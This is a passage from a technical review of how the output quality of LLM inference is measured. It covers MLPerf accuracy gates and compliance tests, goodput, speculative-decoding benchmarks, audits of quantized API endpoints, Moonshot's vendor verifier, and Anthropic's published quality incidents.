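The Llama 2 70B benchmark has 24,576 questions from the OpenOrca dataset, with at most 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. The scoring software compares each of the model's answers with the GPT-4 answer in the dataset, using three ROUGE scores. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words, ROUGE-2 the overlap in pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L the longest sequence of words that both answers share in the same order, allowing gaps. MLCommons says its task force decided against perplexity and MMLU because they don't take the whole generated text into account, and against MAUVE because its results vary between runs.

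| Measure | Reference model | 99% floor | 99.9% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 44.43 | 43.99 | 44.39 |
| ROUGE-2 | 22.04 | 21.81 | 22.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 28.62 | 28.33 | 28.59 |
| Mean length in tokens | 294.45 | 265 | 265 |

This gate mixes a fidelity test with a quality test. It takes its threshold from the reference model but compares outputs with texts from GPT-4. A system could therefore answer every question differently from the reference model and still pass, provided its answers resembled GPT-4's as closely as the reference model's do.

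Word overlap also detects factual errors poorly. Suppose the dataset's answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra". A system that answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney" matches five of the six words and scores 83 on ROUGE-1, while the correct answer "Canberra is the capital city" scores 73. On ROUGE-2, the wrong answer scores 80 and the correct one scores 22.

A rough calculation shows how many such errors could pass. Suppose that the system's answers and GPT-4's are all 200 words long, and that rounding replaces one matching word in some answers with a wrong one. Each error lowers that answer's ROUGE-1 score by half a point and its ROUGE-2 score by at most about one point, because the word belongs to two pairs of adjacent words. The ROUGE-2 floor is therefore the strictest. At 99 per cent, it would allow one wrong word in at least 22 per cent of answers, or about 5,400, and at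 99.9 per cent, in about 540. Alternatively, a system could return gibberish with no matching words for 245 questions at the lower floor or 24 at the higher one.

The 99.9 per cent floor can also reject harmless changes, because it leaves a margin of only 0.044 points on ROUGE-1. If harmless rewording moves individual scores up or down with a standard deviation of 7 points, the average over all the questions has a standard error of 0.045 points. An equally good system would then fail on ROUGE-1 about one time in six.

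In version 4.0, the first round with this benchmark, every submission nevertheless met the stricter floor of 99.9 per cent, so the 99 per cent category stayed empty. Perhaps no option between the two floors was worth taking, or submitters wanted the better label for their marketing.

Principled Technologies' *AMD Instinct GPU MLPerf Inference results* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from the stricter category. After discussing 4-bit arithmetic, the report notes that AMD's chips had the same throughput in both categories and concludes that neither submission "sacrificed output quality". Equal throughput suggests that AMD entered the same configuration twice, and meeting the stricter accuracy requirement shows that three word-overlap scores barely changed on short questions. The experiments on quantized models found losses in hard mathematics, other languages and responses to stereotypes,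 which these scores would mostly miss. MLPerf tests mathematics and long documents, but with other models.

### Length and token checks

Without a length rule, a server could finish more requests by cutting answers short. It would also skip the last tokens of each answer, which require the chip to read the most cache. For Llama 2 70B, version 4.0 required the average answer length to be within 10 per cent of 294.45 tokens. By version 5.1, only the minimum remained for that model, though Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.1 405B kept both limits. Padding answers can raise tokens per second by spreading the work of reading the prompt over more output. ROUGE, as usually computed, penalises extra words, so it partly replaces the missing maximum.

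Real entries differ somewhat from the reference within these limits. AMD's guide to reproducing its version 6.0 result shows sample output of 103,480 tokens per second and 365.7 answers per second, or about 283 tokens per answer. That is 4 per cent below the reference length. Quantization, ordinary rounding or the way the software counts tokens could explain the gap.

Three further checks protect the timing. The first token the model generates must match the one the server reported when it stopped timing the wait for the first token. The token count must match the reported total, and the marker that ends an answer may appear only once.

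| Rule | Shortcut it blocks | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no retraining | Substituting a smaller model | Rounding the weights to 4 bits |
| ROUGE floors | Rounding that changes wording widely | Wrong names and numbers in similar sentences |
| Length floor | Cutting answers well short | Answers up to 10% shorter, or some padding |
| First-token check | Sending a placeholder to stop the clock | A placeholder that stays in the answer |
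| Token-count and end-marker checks | Claiming tokens the model never wrote, or filling answers with end markers | Wordy or repetitive text |
| Latency limits at the 99th percentile | Batches so large that most users wait too long | Very long waits for 1 request in 100 |

### Checking a system while it is timed

MLPerf measures speed and accuracy in separate runs, so a submitter could cheat by using an accurate system for one and a faster, less accurate system for the other. MLPerf uses compliance tests to detect cheating. TEST01 compares a sample of the outputs from a timed run with those from the accuracy run, and TEST04 checks for caching by testing whether the system speeds up when the same input repeats. MLPerf's guide to the tests requires both for the image classifier ResNet-50, but for Llama 2 70B it requires only TEST06, which performs the three token checks. Those checks don't score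 the content of the answers in the timed run.

According to the guide, the tests cover only some of the rules. For Llama 2 70B, catching a system that switches modes depends largely on people reading the code. MLPerf's submission rules provide for a review committee and source code that others can inspect, and the 2019 MLPerf rules require results to follow the "letter and spirit" of the rules. MLCommons also modifies or invalidates some results after publication and keeps a log of the changes.

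Version 6.0 widened the gap between the accuracy run and the timed run by using different data for each when testing GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI (MLCommons, 2026). The accuracy run uses hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, with the model set to reason at length. The timed run asks for summaries of medical articles with little reasoning. Two new tests partly close the gap. TEST07 runs the science questions in performance mode and checks the answers, while TEST09 checks that the average length of the timed summaries is within 10 per cent of the reference implementation's.

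Neither test measures the quality of the summaries. The articles average 5,000 tokens and do not resemble examination questions, so a program could recognise them and process them less accurately, much as the kernels in Gallego's experiments ran different code for different inputs. The reviewers would have to find this special handling in the code.

The same round set MLPerf's first standard for speculative decoding. In a low-latency test of DeepSeek-R1, submitters must use the model's official draft component with fixed settings, and may not retrain or quantize it. Under the standard acceptance rule, a better draft component could not change the output, so these limits mainly keep the measured speed representative of real use. Without them, a team could train the draft component on the benchmark's 4,388 questions and get a higher acceptance rate than users would see. The accuracy target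 guards against a relaxed acceptance rule, which can change the output. Typical acceptance, one such rule, caused a loss of more than 3 points on competition mathematics, and a loss that large here would almost certainly miss the target.

### Newer speed benchmarks

MLCommons released the first demonstration of a newer suite, MLPerf Endpoints, in March 2026. It sends requests to any server with a web address and plots throughput against the speed each user sees. The plots show only measured points, because interpolating between them could suggest what MLCommons (2026) calls "paper performance". MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* describes combining these curves with quality targets and peer review. The targets matter more here than in the older suite, because a tester with only a web address can't inspect the model's weights.

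Companies may still quote speed alone. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports more than ten times the previous generation's throughput per watt on agent tasks. That ratio doesn't measure output quality, so how meaningful it is depends on the benchmark's quality targets.

The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes another widely cited benchmark, InferenceX, the successor to InferenceMAX. Nvidia's performance hub credits InferenceX beside charts that compare systems on cost, energy efficiency, throughput and responsiveness. None of these measures output quality, whereas every MLPerf row on the same page states a target accuracy. The charts alone don't show whether two systems at the same speed gave equally good answers. To judge that, a reader would also need an accuracy result for the exact configuration plotted.

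### Recurring faults in research papers

Researchers who propose new serving systems usually design their own speed tests. Agrawal and colleagues assessed the tests of 12 such systems against their checklist. Nine tests covered too narrow a range of workloads, nine reported averages that could hide long waits, and seven did not show how performance varied between requests.

The paper on one system, LoongServe, reported modest-looking delays per input token for prompts of up to 500,000 tokens, but these imply waits of thousands to tens of thousands of seconds before the first word. Another system, NanoFlow, had 1.91 times the throughput of its baseline, but its developers' tests showed that the central idea contributed only 16 per cent when isolated. Agrawal and colleagues praise the developers for publishing that breakdown.

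Workload also affects how well MLPerf results predict performance in use. In traffic from Microsoft's Azure service in 2024, the median answer was 41 tokens in conversations and 8 in programming, while the reference answers in MLPerf's Llama 2 70B benchmark average 294. Those medians aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's mean, but a server tuned for long answers may do worse on short ones.

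### Goodput

Some engineers report goodput, the number of requests per second that a server completes within set latency limits. If a server completes 100 requests per second and 80 of them meet the limits, its throughput is 100 and its goodput is 80. Agrawal and colleagues define a related measure, capacity, as the highest request rate a server can sustain while meeting such limits.

The usual definition of goodput does not include quality. In vLLM's benchmarking tool, which IntuitionLabs quotes, the user specifies "service level objectives for goodput", which are limits on waiting times. Suppose the server in the example, with a goodput of 80 requests per second, answers 90 per cent of them correctly. It then gives 72 timely, correct answers per second. A more heavily quantized version might meet the latency limits for 95 requests per second but answer only 75 per cent correctly. Goodput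 would rise from 80 to 95, while the number of timely, correct answers per second would fall to about 71.

Sisodia's proposal to count only tokens that meet both latency and quality limits would avoid this, but it needs a way to score each answer. MLPerf's server test is simpler. It reports the highest load a system can sustain within the latency limits and separately requires the system to pass the quality gate.

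### Random prompts and speculative decoding

Speed tests often use random tokens as prompts, which are easy to generate at any length. This works reasonably well for ordinary decoding in a model that uses all its weights for every token, because the time per step barely depends on the text. But in speculative decoding, speed depends on how often the target model accepts the draft, which in turn depends on how predictable the text is.

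*SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that random prompts distort the acceptance rate. A model may treat the prompt as noise and reply with a stock acknowledgement, which is easy to draft, so acceptance is too high. Or it may pick out a stray keyword and invent an answer about it, which usually makes acceptance too low. Overall, the paper reports that synthetic inputs overstated real throughput.

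They estimate the speed-up as

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{t_{\text{ordinary}} \times L}{t_{\text{speculative}}}$$

where each $t$ is the time per step and $L$ is the average number of tokens per speculative step. If a speculative step takes 1.25 times as long as an ordinary one, 2.5 tokens per step give a twofold speed-up. If stock replies raised $L$ to 3.5, the test would report 2.8 times.

Random prompts also distort timings for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Such prompts can send most tokens to the same few groups of weights, so the measured time per step is wrong even without speculative decoding.

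*SPEED-Bench* uses real text instead. It measures acceptance with 880 varied prompts, and throughput with 1,536 prompts at each of five lengths from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The researchers work for Nvidia and disclose that it leads the development of two of the draft models they tested. Their benchmark doesn't need to score answers if the software implements the standard acceptance rule correctly.

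### Speed, memory and fidelity together

*SiliconBench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports speed, memory use and fidelity for nine serving engines on an Apple desktop computer. It measures fidelity by having each engine sort 1,146 supply-chain incidents into eight classes and comparing the engine's score with that of vLLM on an Nvidia chip. The main test uses a small Qwen model with the same 16-bit weights in every engine.

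With 16 chat requests at once, the engines ollama and vllm-metal had throughput within 1 per cent of each other. When the prompt included five worked examples, vllm-metal scored 74.2 out of 100 on the classification task and the reference scored 73.6, but ollama scored 44.6. Without examples, ollama matched the reference, so it would have passed a test that used only the simpler prompt. The researchers suspect that the way ollama formats multiple examples caused the low score. On prompts that called software tools, ollama also sent about 254 tokens with no content, which were counted as output in the throughput figure.

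The engines also differed in memory use. Ollama used 94 to 97 per cent of Apple's recommended memory limit, even with one request at a time, leaving little for a user's other programs. Only three of the nine engines completed enough requests, matched the reference and ran all three models in the study.

The fidelity test was sensitive enough to expose a 29-point loss, but it is narrow, covering one classification task and mostly small models. The researchers counted engines as matching if they were within about 1.5 points of the reference, but did not measure the variation between runs, so this is not a formal test of equivalence.

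### When a speed table is enough

Anyone can produce a simple speed table in minutes, and its single unit makes many chips easy to compare. Quality tests are demanding enough that MLCommons uses only one of its three GPT-OSS accuracy datasets in TEST07. They can also slow publication, and MLCommons designed Endpoints for continuous submissions because six-monthly rounds couldn't keep up with new models.

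A speed table alone is enough when the systems differ only by a software change that someone has verified to be lossless. Scoring each system's output quality would then add only noise. A team can carefully test the output of a new scheduler or sampler once on each type of chip, then time it under many loads.

The verification is essential, though. Every engine in the main *SiliconBench* test ran uncompressed weights, so a table limited to "unquantized" systems would still have listed ollama among the fastest for chat.

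## Observation: audits and failures of commercial AI services

Most people who use a language model rely on a company to run it. They send prompts to the company's API, the interface through which software requests answers, and usually pay by the token. Several companies often sell the same open model at different speeds and prices. MLPerf's reviewers can read a submitter's code, but customers see only the answers, how long they take and what they are charged. Outsiders therefore have to infer what a service is running from its output. If something is wrong with that output, they rarely learn why unless the company explains.

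### Comparing a service with the published weights

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) presents a test that customers can run. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, to the service and to a trusted copy of the published weights, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The tester then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

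It does this by counting matches. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If $R$ stands for the reference weights, $S$ for the service and $\bar{k}$ for the average similarity of a pair of answers, the distance between the two is

$$D = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{SS} - 2\,\bar{k}_{RS}$$

$D$ is a form of the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Suppose each answer is one token long, and the reference chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the service chooses among them with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Two reference answers then match 46 per cent of the time, two service answers match 42 per cent of the time, and a reference answer matches a service answer 40 per cent of the time, so $D$ is 0.46 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.40, or 0.08. If the distributions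 were the same, $D$ would be zero apart from sampling noise.

To judge whether a measured distance is more than noise, the tester can pool the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two sets, and recompute $D$ each time. If few random splits give a distance as large as the measured one, the service probably differs from the reference.

Counting matches position by position can miss real differences between services. If one service answers "Paris, France" half the time and "Rome, Italy" the other half, and another answers "Paris, Italy" and "Rome, France" equally often, each word appears in each position at the same rate for both, so the distance between them is zero. Gao and colleagues still chose this measure because it needs few samples. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test's median power, its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 per cent against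 quantized and watermarked models, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

The test is often less powerful in practice because many services return text instead of tokens, so it has to compare characters. When comparing characters, it detected a 4-bit version of the 8-billion-weight Llama-3.1 every time. It detected an 8-bit version only 7 per cent of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate, so a service could run at 8 bits and still pass.

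### Eleven of 31 endpoints

An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves one model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, serving four Llama models. They compared each endpoint's answers with those of the same model run at 32-bit and at 16-bit precision, and flagged 11 endpoints whose answers differed from both. The false-alarm rate was at most about 1 per cent per endpoint, so less than one false alarm would be expected among the 31.

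All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together. The researchers shared nothing with the providers before publication, so the paper has no replies that might explain the failures.

Some of the failures could have causes other than cost-cutting. For one prompt about a book of interviews with horror actors, the paper prints three answers from Perplexity's 8-billion-weight Llama-3, and all three name the same publisher and year. The three answers from the reference weights vary much more. The testers had requested a temperature of one, but a lower temperature would produce this pattern and would not save the provider money.

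The test measures fidelity, which is only loosely related to quality. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two versions of a model explained about 39 per cent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs were far apart but had almost the same accuracy, often because both versions failed nearly every problem, but in different ways.

### Providers who want to avoid detection

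In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how well such tests detect a substitution that a provider is trying to hide. They simulated the deception, so their results show what a provider could do but are not evidence that any provider does so.

Methods that use only the text of the answers did poorly at detecting quantized models. Trained classifiers could not tell a quantized model's answers from the original's. Asking a model to identify itself reveals its model family at best, and the provider can change its answer with a hidden instruction. Gao and colleagues' test loses power if the provider sends only some requests to the cheaper model. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

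Checking a service's token probabilities works better, but many services don't report them. Cai and colleagues also discuss secure hardware that can certify which program is running, but using it would need the provider's cooperation.

A customer can also wrongly conclude that a provider swapped the model. The same model's outputs can differ greatly between reputable providers because their software differs, so a difference alone doesn't prove a swap.

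### A discount that became a premium

*Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, an audit from August 2026, measured what customers pay for a correct answer. The auditors bought answers from two models, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to competing providers. Z.AI, the developer of GLM 5.2, released it in 8-bit form, and other companies later quantized it to 4 bits. DeepSeek trained V4 Flash to run at 4 bits. For each model, the auditors compared the developer's own endpoint with two 4-bit endpoints from other companies.

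The test ran 30 hard mathematics problems three times each, for 90 requests per endpoint. The table gives prices relative to the developer's endpoint.

| Model and 4-bit endpoint | Listed price per token | Price per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2, DeepInfra | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| GLM 5.2, Parasail | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepInfra | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AtlasCloud | 1.00 | 1.15 |

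The price per solved problem depends on the price per token, the number of tokens billed and the number of problems solved:

$$\text{relative price per solved problem} = \text{price ratio} \times \text{token ratio} \times \frac{\text{problems solved by developer's endpoint}}{\text{problems solved by other endpoint}}$$

Z.AI's endpoint solved 88 of the 90, DeepInfra's 82 and Parasail's 85. If output tokens make up nearly all of the bill, the published prices imply that DeepInfra billed about 1.52 times as many tokens as Z.AI, and Parasail about 1.35 times as many:

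$$0.68 \times 1.52 \times \frac{88}{82} \approx 1.11 \qquad\qquad 1.00 \times 1.35 \times \frac{88}{85} \approx 1.40$$

Most of the extra tokens came from three DeepInfra answers and two Parasail answers that reached the limit of 65,536 tokens without giving a result. Parasail's two made up 27 per cent of what the auditors spent there, and without them its average price per request was only 1 per cent above Z.AI's. The typical answer from DeepInfra was 6 per cent longer. If that had been the only increase in tokens, DeepInfra would have been about 23 per cent cheaper per solved problem, even with fewer correct answers.

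The reversal in price therefore depends on five runaways, and the auditors say that the difference between five and none is not statistically significant. They had preregistered the runaway rate as their main outcome. Their choice of problems also favoured the developer's endpoint, because they kept only problems that it had already solved once. During that selection, that endpoint had runaways on 4 of 45 candidate problems, a higher rate than either 4-bit endpoint had in the main test, though the candidates included problems the auditors later dropped.

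The evidence that the output changed is stronger. Using Gao and colleagues' test, the auditors found that both 4-bit GLM endpoints differed from Z.AI's own, but they detected no difference between either DeepSeek endpoint and DeepSeek's own. This fits their explanation that rounding a finished model does more harm than training it for low precision, but they tested only one model of each kind.

A buyer would have had trouble seeing any of this in advance. Nvidia's description of a 4-bit GLM 5.2 lists benchmark scores that fell by at most 0.81 points and rose on three of five tests. The usage reports from the two 4-bit GLM 5.2 endpoints were also misleading, because they counted fewer than 60 per cent of the reasoning tokens returned. The auditors think this is a bug. The total token counts used for billing were accurate.

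Longer answers can also cancel a gain in speed. The audit cites a laboratory study in which a small Qwen model's kernels ran 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16 bits, but the model took longer to finish a benchmark (292 seconds instead of 285).

### A developer checks its resellers

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the open Kimi models, sells access to them in competition with other providers. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests these services, focusing on tool calls, the structured requests through which a model runs other software. It sends 4,000 requests to each service and compares the results with those of Moonshot's own API. The company says that customers often choose a provider by latency and cost and may overlook differences in accuracy.

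The verifier computes two scores. Trigger similarity measures how well a service agrees with Moonshot's API about when to call a tool. It is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of the service's calls that Moonshot's API also made and the share of the API's calls that the service also made. Schema accuracy is the share of calls in the required format. Because sampling is random, even repeated runs of Moonshot's own API reached a trigger similarity of about 84 per cent for the K2 0905 model. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 80 per cent. The table shows some results from November 2025.

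| Service for K2 0905 | Trigger similarity (%) | Calls made | Schema accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | reference | 1,274 | 100 |
| Fireworks | 80 or more | 1,453 | 100 |
| vLLM (open-source software) | 80 or more | 1,325 | 76.0 |
| SGLang (open-source software) | 80 or more | 1,269 | 73.1 |
| Together | 80 or more | 1,266 | 72.0 |
| Groq | 69.5 | 1,042 | 100 |
| Nebius | 50.6 | 644 | 84.5 |

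Ten of the twelve outside vendors met the threshold for trigger similarity. Four of those ten had a schema accuracy of 72 to 73 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for Moonshot. The open-source engines did hardly better when running the published weights directly, so the most likely explanation is that the four vendors were using similar software without Moonshot's extra safeguards.

The results also varied by model. On the same day, DeepInfra had 100 per cent schema accuracy on K2 0905 but 86.9 per cent on K2 Thinking, another Kimi model. A company that sacrificed quality on every model would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

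Moonshot AI has a commercial interest in showing that its own service is best. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* cites an outside evaluation by Andon Labs that also favoured the official API on tool calls. Moonshot also publishes its test code and half of the test set, so others can repeat much of the work.

Publishing half the questions also lets vendors tune for them. A vendor can reach 100 per cent schema accuracy with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. That makes the calls usable but doesn't make the model choose the right tool. Groq's calls, for example, were all valid, but its trigger similarity was too low.

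Moonshot AI released a newer version of the verifier with its Kimi K2.6 model. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks, including image reading, competition mathematics and a full programming test. The mathematics problems require long answers, which Moonshot says expose attention cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers, so few customers will run it themselves.

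Marketplaces can also use quality data to decide where requests go. By default, OpenRouter runs every request that includes tools through a step called Auto Exacto, which reorders the available providers to favour those that handle such requests well. Requests without tools don't go through this step.

### Templates, parsers and sampling defaults

A faithful copy of the weights can fail badly even when no one is trying to save money. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer describes running Moonshot's test on the K2 0905 weights, using vLLM. Moonshot's API had produced more than 1,200 successful tool calls, but the first run on vLLM produced 218.

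The developer found three faults, all in the handling of text around the model:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often carried on with plain text. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only those settings that a model's template declares openly, and this one was hidden.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure, which the template then printed into the prompt as if it were text.
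- The code that reads tool calls expected identifiers in one exact format and discarded calls that deviated slightly.

Corrections to the template and the prompt raised the number of successful calls to 1,007, but 318 calls still failed, often because the model called a tool that wasn't in the request. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding, but vLLM had no equivalent.

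Moonshot's API adds safeguards that are not part of the published weights, which complicates the choice of reference. A vendor that serves the weights exactly can still fail a comparison with the API. If a vendor adds its own safeguards, its output may be closer to the API's but further from that of the weights alone.

Sampling defaults are another common cause. When users reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI traced a significant portion of the cases to wrong decoding settings. It then set fixed values for the temperature and the truncation setting in its own API, but still found widespread, subtler differences between its API and other services.

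Differences in rounding between chips can also change answers. Kübler and colleagues saw no measurable loss of accuracy in a small Llama model when they changed the chip or the number of chips. Hardware can affect accuracy much more in reasoning models, because a tiny difference early on can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a different result.

### Anthropic's bugs of 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, had become worse. On 9 September, Anthropic's incident page *Model output quality* (2025) acknowledged two bugs and said that one had affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Eight days later, Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) described three bugs and reported that 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests had been affected at the peak.

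The 16 per cent came from a routing error that sent some requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a million-token context. The error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing made it much more common. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected far more than others. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests peaked at only 0.18 per cent. A customer comparing the two services that day could have found a difference in quality that neither company intended.

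A separate misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips led to an error in a performance optimisation. The error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

The remaining bug involved approximate top-k, a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. Engineers accept its small errors because these should affect only the least probable tokens. But with certain batch sizes, a compiler fault made it drop the most probable token. If that happened to the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the result would be (0, 0.75, 0.25), and the tokens would arrive just as quickly. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until August, when Anthropic's engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

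Anthropic's benchmarks and safety tests did not show the degradation users reported, partly, the company says, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn criticises an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. Testing the sampler against a known distribution might have caught the missing token, but the test would have needed the right batch sizes, and the fault sometimes disappeared when engineers switched on debugging tools.

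Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its account of the bugs is consistent with that, but two of them arose in code meant to make generation faster. The company has since switched to exact top-k and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Anthropic's product changes of 2026

Speed and cost were more direct motives in the case of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Users complained about its quality for about six weeks in the spring of 2026, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three product changes. The API and the inference system were unaffected, so an API test like Gao and colleagues' would not have detected the problem.

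On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had shown slightly lower intelligence and much lower latency on most tasks. The company told users about the change and let them reverse it, but most kept the default. After complaints, Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April and called the change the wrong trade-off.

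On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make idle sessions faster and cheaper to resume. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the program was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting the reasoning at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also kept invalidating the stored prompt, which probably made those sessions more expensive. Anthropic believes the invalidated prompts are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

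The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and enough context, it found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages, because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. Weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3 per cent drop on one test, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on every such change and to release risky changes gradually.

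### Whether competition on speed is to blame

These cases show that outputs differ between services and over time, but outside audits seldom reveal why. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether a flagged endpoint used lower precision, a different temperature or a faulty template. The causes are known mainly where providers published them, and a provider that had secretly lowered precision to win customers would have little reason to do so.

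The audits also don't link fidelity to speed. Gao and colleagues' audit and Moonshot's results don't report how fast each endpoint was, and the GLM comparison is about price. A better study would record speed, price and distance from the reference for many endpoints over several months, and check whether output changes when a provider becomes faster. Even then, a provider could innocently change both speed and output by switching to a new serving engine.

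The economic argument that competition does harm is plausible. The GLM audit compares the market to one for "lemons", goods with faults that buyers can't see, where sellers get no reward for better quality. Anthropic's reversals are evidence against this, since users noticed the loss of quality and the company gave up some speed in response. But those users could complain to the developer about a product they used every day, which is harder for someone whose software calls a different provider each time.

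One case in the GLM audit comes closer to showing that speed was the motive. In June 2026, the provider Umans tried a 4-bit version of GLM 5.2 that generated more than 200 tokens per second and needed about 420 gigabytes per copy, compared with 744 at 8 bits. Users reported that the model's reasoning collapsed in long sessions. Umans withdrew the version after a four-day trial and now serves models only at the precision their developers trained them for.
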